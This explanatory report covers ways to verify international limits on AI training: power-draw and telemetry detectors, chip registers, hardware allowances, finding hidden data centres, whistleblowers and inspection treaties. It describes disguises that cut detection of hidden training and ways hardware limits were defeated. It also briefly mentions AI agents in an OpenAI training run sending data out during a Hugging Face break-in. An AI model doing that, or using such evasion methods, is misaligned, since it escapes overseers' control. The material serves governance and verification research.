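In the workshop paper *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the model or its data. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips per run. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training.

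They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise that the new version had not been trained on.

Rahman and Tajdari warn that these results hold only if the readings are genuine. A company that owns the chips controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them. Preventing this would require protected counters, signed messages and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. In a rented cluster, the cloud company usually controls the reporting software, so it could use such a classifier on its customers much sooner.

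An inspector can measure the electricity a chip draws instead of trusting the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. After learning from some disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the four they tried. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added test for when the weights change. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

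In the most recent test, from late November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it did the work its owner had declared, then flagged anything that differed. The detector needed no examples of cheating, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

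That false-alarm rate is low for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips raising them together, which a large training run should cause. The rate for busy chips is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. But when the recording included some training, the detector could miss hidden training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training they had arranged themselves.

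Measuring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip. During a large run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate, using only two power readings a second. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs disguised this way were still detected over a day. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. At that rate, disguising a $140 million run would add $130 million to $374 million to its cost. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre,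 and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. A small amount of computation that uses a lot of energy per operation can therefore draw the same power as a large amount that uses little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the chips' full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. That bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the paper also identifies a way to schedule work that would hide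 at least 41%.

The figure fell to 5.9% if inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. On the 100,000-chip cluster, 5.9% of full capacity over 29 days is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the EU threshold. Inspectors who need a FLOP count will have to get it from records or on-chip counters, and use power measurements mainly to identify the type of work.

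Belfield describes a simpler check in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An auditor sends a small cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the check would suit chips that a developer has declared idle.

### Checking who rents the chips

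*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today and identity checks as only slightly further off. A cloud company would check customers as banks check new clients, by finding out who owns and runs the business and what it wants the chips for. Biden's 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers.

A cloud company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the authorities at some fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours at the speeds given earlier, so an alert at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. But a customer that divided the work equally among four companies would use only 1.75 million at each. To detect this, the companies or the regulator would have to combine the totals, and no system for this exists.

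Identity checks are most useful for finding new developers, because the largest laboratories are well known and many have their own data centres. This may be why only two of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include identity checks, while seven include on-site inspections.

### Chips that enforce limits themselves

Chips could also limit how much computation they perform. Under one proposal, each chip would have an allowance of operations and would stop when the allowance ran out unless it received a new licence signed with the authority's secret key. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, the authority could allow each chip 10^21 operations, which would last 29 days. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, since an engineer could load the licence by hand.

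*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build such a limit:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip | An attacker must defeat many of them; 10,000 would take up less than 1% of an H100 | No protective casing around them |
| One supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip | Easier to protect from tampering | A single point of failure; nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
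| Counters that current chips already contain | Cheapest and quickest | Designed for finding faults, so the weakest against a determined owner |

None of these exists as a working system for AI training. Shavit cites a simpler precedent from Nvidia, which in 2021 sold gaming cards designed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and in 2022 a mining company found a way to restore full speed. Miners only wanted to make money, so a limit meant to restrain governments would have to be far stronger.

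An allowance also can't distinguish between the approved run and another of the same size. To tell them apart, a chip would have to recognise what it is running. Scher's catalogue includes restricting chips to approved models, but he gives this the lowest priority of his five ways to check declared chips. Whoever held the signing keys would also have great power over the chips' owners, which is a good reason for a foreign government to refuse to buy the chips.

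### Purpose and danger

A company can use the same kinds of chips to train a model that repairs software flaws or one that exploits them, and power readings can't show which it is training. An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared, possibly for an innocent reason. It doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, since the detector also flagged a run that discarded every update to the weights.

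A verified transcript reveals much more because it contains the data, the settings and the finished weights. Inspectors could search the data for dangerous material and test the model directly. These tests would have the same weaknesses as other safety tests, and inspectors would still need interviews and internal documents to learn what the developer intended.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the limits of hardware evidence. OpenAI's chips were running the reinforcement learning and tests that the company had planned, so a check for undeclared work would probably not have flagged anything. At best, a hashed record of network traffic might have helped investigators confirm afterwards what the agents had sent out.

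### Secrecy, cost and the chips already in use

Checking a transcript requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets, including the weights. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection, and only the verdict would leave it. The cluster has to be similar enough to the developer's own to repeat parts of the training, which is a problem if the developer uses chips that nobody else can buy.

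Even power measurements could reveal secrets to a foreign inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to work out a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second, so inspectors could probably use slower probes that capture less. Any treaty should specify the slowest probe that works.

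The running costs seem manageable. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector could do 300 checks in under four months. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% of training costs much more readily than one of 20%. On a $140 million run, those overheads would be $1.4 million and $28 million. Nobody has run the whole scheme at scale, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the actual overhead.

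Chip security is a more serious problem. An owner can take a chip apart at leisure, and Shavit accepts that a capable attacker could then defeat its protections. He relies on the attack leaving physical damage that an inspector would notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly argues for making tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. But a chip could also be sabotaged during design or manufacture, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who does this.

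New chips also take years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering and another four years for enough data centres to install it. If work began now, enough data centres would have it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, long after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research. Many older chips would still be running, and some lack the security features that snapshots need.

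Probes, power meters and network taps can be installed in existing data centres, so they could provide evidence years earlier. A sensible next step would be to test them on a real training run in a volunteer company's data centre and check the results against the company's own records. This would show how many false alarms occur on a large cluster, which experiments on a single chip can't measure.

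## How could undeclared training be found?

Embedded evaluators, power meters and hashed records can only check chips that inspectors already know about. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. How hard they are to find depends on who is hiding them, and he discusses three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established company, and academics or other small groups with few resources.

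| Who is hiding | What they need | What could give them away |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Thousands of chips or more, a site, a power supply and trusted staff | Missing chips, construction, electricity use, a defector |
| A known company | Time on its own chips, or chips rented through another firm | Bills, job schedules, employees, a model better than its declared training explains |
| A small group | A few chips and some rare skills | Publications, recruitment, an informer |

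If a company hides a run in its own data centres, it is mostly up to the inspectors already there to find it. The run is harder to find if the company rents chips through a front company. But a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the rental price used earlier, and payments of that size leave invoices and bank records that financial investigators can follow.

### Following the chips

Nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for printing them. A secret project therefore has to buy, divert or steal chips made by one of a few companies.

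Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a register that gives every advanced chip an identity number and logs each sale. It could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would be responsible, so every reseller would have a reason to check its customers. Governments could compare the register with customs records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using those records to track the main components of large computing sites.

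Random checks would work well against large diversions. Suppose the register listed all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips and 100,000 of them had gone to a secret site. Inspectors who asked to see 600 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that its owner couldn't produce. If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 60,000 checks for the same chance.

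Inspectors could do some of this remotely, because the timed puzzles that show whether a chip is busy also show how far away it could be. A chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back and can't go faster than light. If a chip doesn't answer, it may be missing, but inspectors wouldn't know from this where it is.

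A new register would also miss chips sold before it began. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify most of the other owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those are probably spread among small legitimate owners. Even so, a hidden cluster could contain up to about a million chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

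Old chips matter less each year if the aim is only to stop a secret project from overtaking the leading companies. Belfield notes that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is quickly out of date. But old chips still matter if the aim is to stop anyone from crossing a fixed threshold. In that case, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is right that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

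### Buildings, power and heat

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. The table combines the estimates of size and cooling in *How to Catch a GPU* with the chip speed used in earlier examples.

| Hidden H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|
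| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 3 days | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9 to 10 months | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 MW. A program for recognising them found all those above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. None of the operators was trying to hide these sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

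So a hidden site near the limit of what satellites detect could cross the EU threshold in a month. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes the worst case, that developers will also be able to split a training run between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites of 1,000 chips would then do the work of one site of 10,000, and each would look like a supermarket from above.

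Electricity records can narrow the search. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady load of 10 MW is only a reason to look closer. Foreign investigators would also need the power company's cooperation, which a state hiding a training run would refuse. The state could also keep the site off the grid by building a private power plant for it.

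*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the heat would be very hard to detect. With a current of 0.17 metres per second, even 200 MW of waste heat would warm the surface by no more than about 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and even then it would be hard to tell the hum of a data centre from that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

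Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a training site underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and engineers often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning parts by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think investigators would most likely find an underwater site while ships were building or servicing it. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and other governments can track them. A state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where deliveries attract little attention and technicians can walk in.

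### Researchers, electricians and accountants

A secret site needs people as well as chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers, the officials who approved the project, builders, maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff among those who would know about one. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 50 people, the chance would be 39%.

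A state can reduce the odds that staff reveal undeclared training by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, though it will probably still need technicians for the building. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as "unclear", and give no percentage for any of them. Governments could get better evidence by hiding a test cluster in a friendly country and seeing whether another team could find it.

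A whistleblower in a secret state project risks prison or worse, and their relatives may too. Scher suggests large rewards and a guarantee of asylum that covers the family. Asylum would do little for someone who couldn't leave the country, so Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and foreign inspectors. The meetings would all be the same length, so that an employer couldn't identify an informer by how long theirs lasted.

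Intelligence agencies can look for projects that nobody reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests watching for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, companies that look like fronts, and industrial sites that could become data centres. Agencies can also learn from what researchers publish or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. A halt in publishing is less informative in AI, since the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. However, members of a small group may publish forbidden results because they believe in their work.

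Economic data can also point to undeclared training, but too late to prevent it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), public discussion and financial data are likely to show when a country is earning a lot from AI. This evidence would miss a project that used its model only for weapons or further AI research.

Intelligence seems to have uncovered a secret project in a similar case. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that its agencies had identified as a secret nuclear reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that it very probably had been one. But the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to check an accusation before anyone acted on it.

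### Short-notice inspections

One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Governments may fear that the accused country will retaliate with a request of its own, or that the inspectors will find nothing. An AI agreement could make requests less hostile by giving each side a yearly quota, as the New START nuclear treaty did with 18 inspections a year.

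The convention's deadlines work better for inspecting chips than software. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. The country could delete a model in minutes, but 100,000 chips fill about 12,500 servers, and removing those in under five days would take a convoy of lorries that satellites could see.

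The convention also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. In an AI inspection, this would hide what the chips had been used for. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would reduce the problem by banning concentrations of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors who found a hidden hall of servers would then have proof of a violation without reading any files.

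A country might still refuse access. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear verification, and make it a violation in itself.

### Research on eight chips

None of these methods would reliably find a handful of chips in an office, and a lot of AI research needs no more than that. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that eight H100 chips were enough for about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett added up the computation that the original papers described for 36 pre-training innovations. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed in the earlier examples, eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours.

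Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, innovations that companies kept secret, and everything in post-training. The discoveries therefore took more compute than estimated, perhaps much more. But the researchers had little reason to save compute and might have managed with less under a strict limit. The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still too few for satellites to detect.

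A large training run still needs a large number of chips, and the methods for finding those chips work as well as before. Eight H100s would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 FLOP and almost a thousand to perform 10^26, so a small group could not secretly train a frontier model on so few chips.

But better algorithms gradually make smaller clusters dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could perform in 36 days. A treaty that limited only training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold, until it covered sites that looked like any other building.

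That is also the argument for restricting some research, and Scher lists 28 ways to help verify such limits: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring known organisations, five for checking declared chips and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements fairly soon, but Scher says some other methods, especially those that check how chips are used, need a lot of development first. He ranks lie detectors and sting operations lowest among the methods for finding secret projects.

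The most promising of these methods for catching small groups is to review training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar techniques. A group could discover a technique on eight hidden chips, but it would want a big cluster to test it at scale and then use it, and reviewers might notice it there. They would miss a state that could do this later work in a large secret data centre.

Scher also expects that making the research a crime would deter most people, leaving perhaps 1 to 10% of the present effort, a figure he calls speculative. The number of willing people will matter much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

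### How countries could share the work

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have the United States and China lead a coalition that they hope nearly every country would join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would rule out training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep in one place without monitoring, would need 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

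Under the draft agreement, a technical body would coordinate inspections, and intelligence and police agencies would help locate chips. The United States and China would also check each other independently. This is probably unavoidable, because a council that began with only those two members could hardly rule against either. If a country broke the agreement, sanctions would come first, but members could go further to disrupt a project, so governments would have a strong reason to be sure of their evidence.

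In Belfield's more modest plan, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of mutual hostility, fear of spying and China's objections to existing chip controls.

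Starting with allies would be easier, but the agency couldn't inspect China, the country the United States worries about most. It would have to rely on limiting China's supply of chips, and couldn't send inspectors if intelligence pointed to a secret site there. Belfield's plan is therefore better suited to keeping chips from those who don't already have them, while the MIRI draft is meant for the harder problem of two rivals checking each other.

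Neither plan needs an international spy agency. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national governments, which already do it, and note that these governments have often alerted the IAEA to violations. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. An international team could then inspect the suspected site, so other countries would not have to take an accuser's word.

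Verification would take time to develop. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Belfield points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree its model for thorough inspections until the early 1970s. The MIRI draft could take effect in stages, with exchanges of information before any limits on training.

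Both plans are still proposals. In 2026 much of the public pressure for American and Chinese cooperation came from people in the industry, including Amodei, who wants talks with China, and the company employees who signed the July statement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. Joint tests of that technology would be a useful subject for early talks, because they wouldn't require either government to slow down first.

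### Limiting the search

The same tools could help a government spy on critics, suppress legitimate research or steal trade secrets. The risk grows as the search moves from buildings to people, because a register of data centre chips affects mainly large companies, while restrictions on research could mean watching thousands or tens of thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues say that if algorithms kept improving, even ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, and use this as another argument for restricting research early.

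They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon. To anyone who doubts that, the surveillance is a definite harm with a speculative benefit. A government could start by monitoring chips and buildings, which intrudes far less on private life, and require stronger evidence of danger before monitoring researchers.

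Several safeguards would make abuse harder. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants, and that a researcher's own country could supervise interviews. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to agreed questions, limit oversight to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any shutdown of chips. They decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could easily misuse them. Limiting oversight to large projects would protect small laboratories but leave the research in Barnett's study largely unmonitored.

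Sovereignty is hardest to protect at military sites, where an inspector looking for AI chips might see other secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. A state that wanted to allow inspections without exposing its other secrets could easily do this for new buildings. For existing military computers, the parties would have to agree in advance on what inspectors could see, such as the number and type of chips but none of the data on them.
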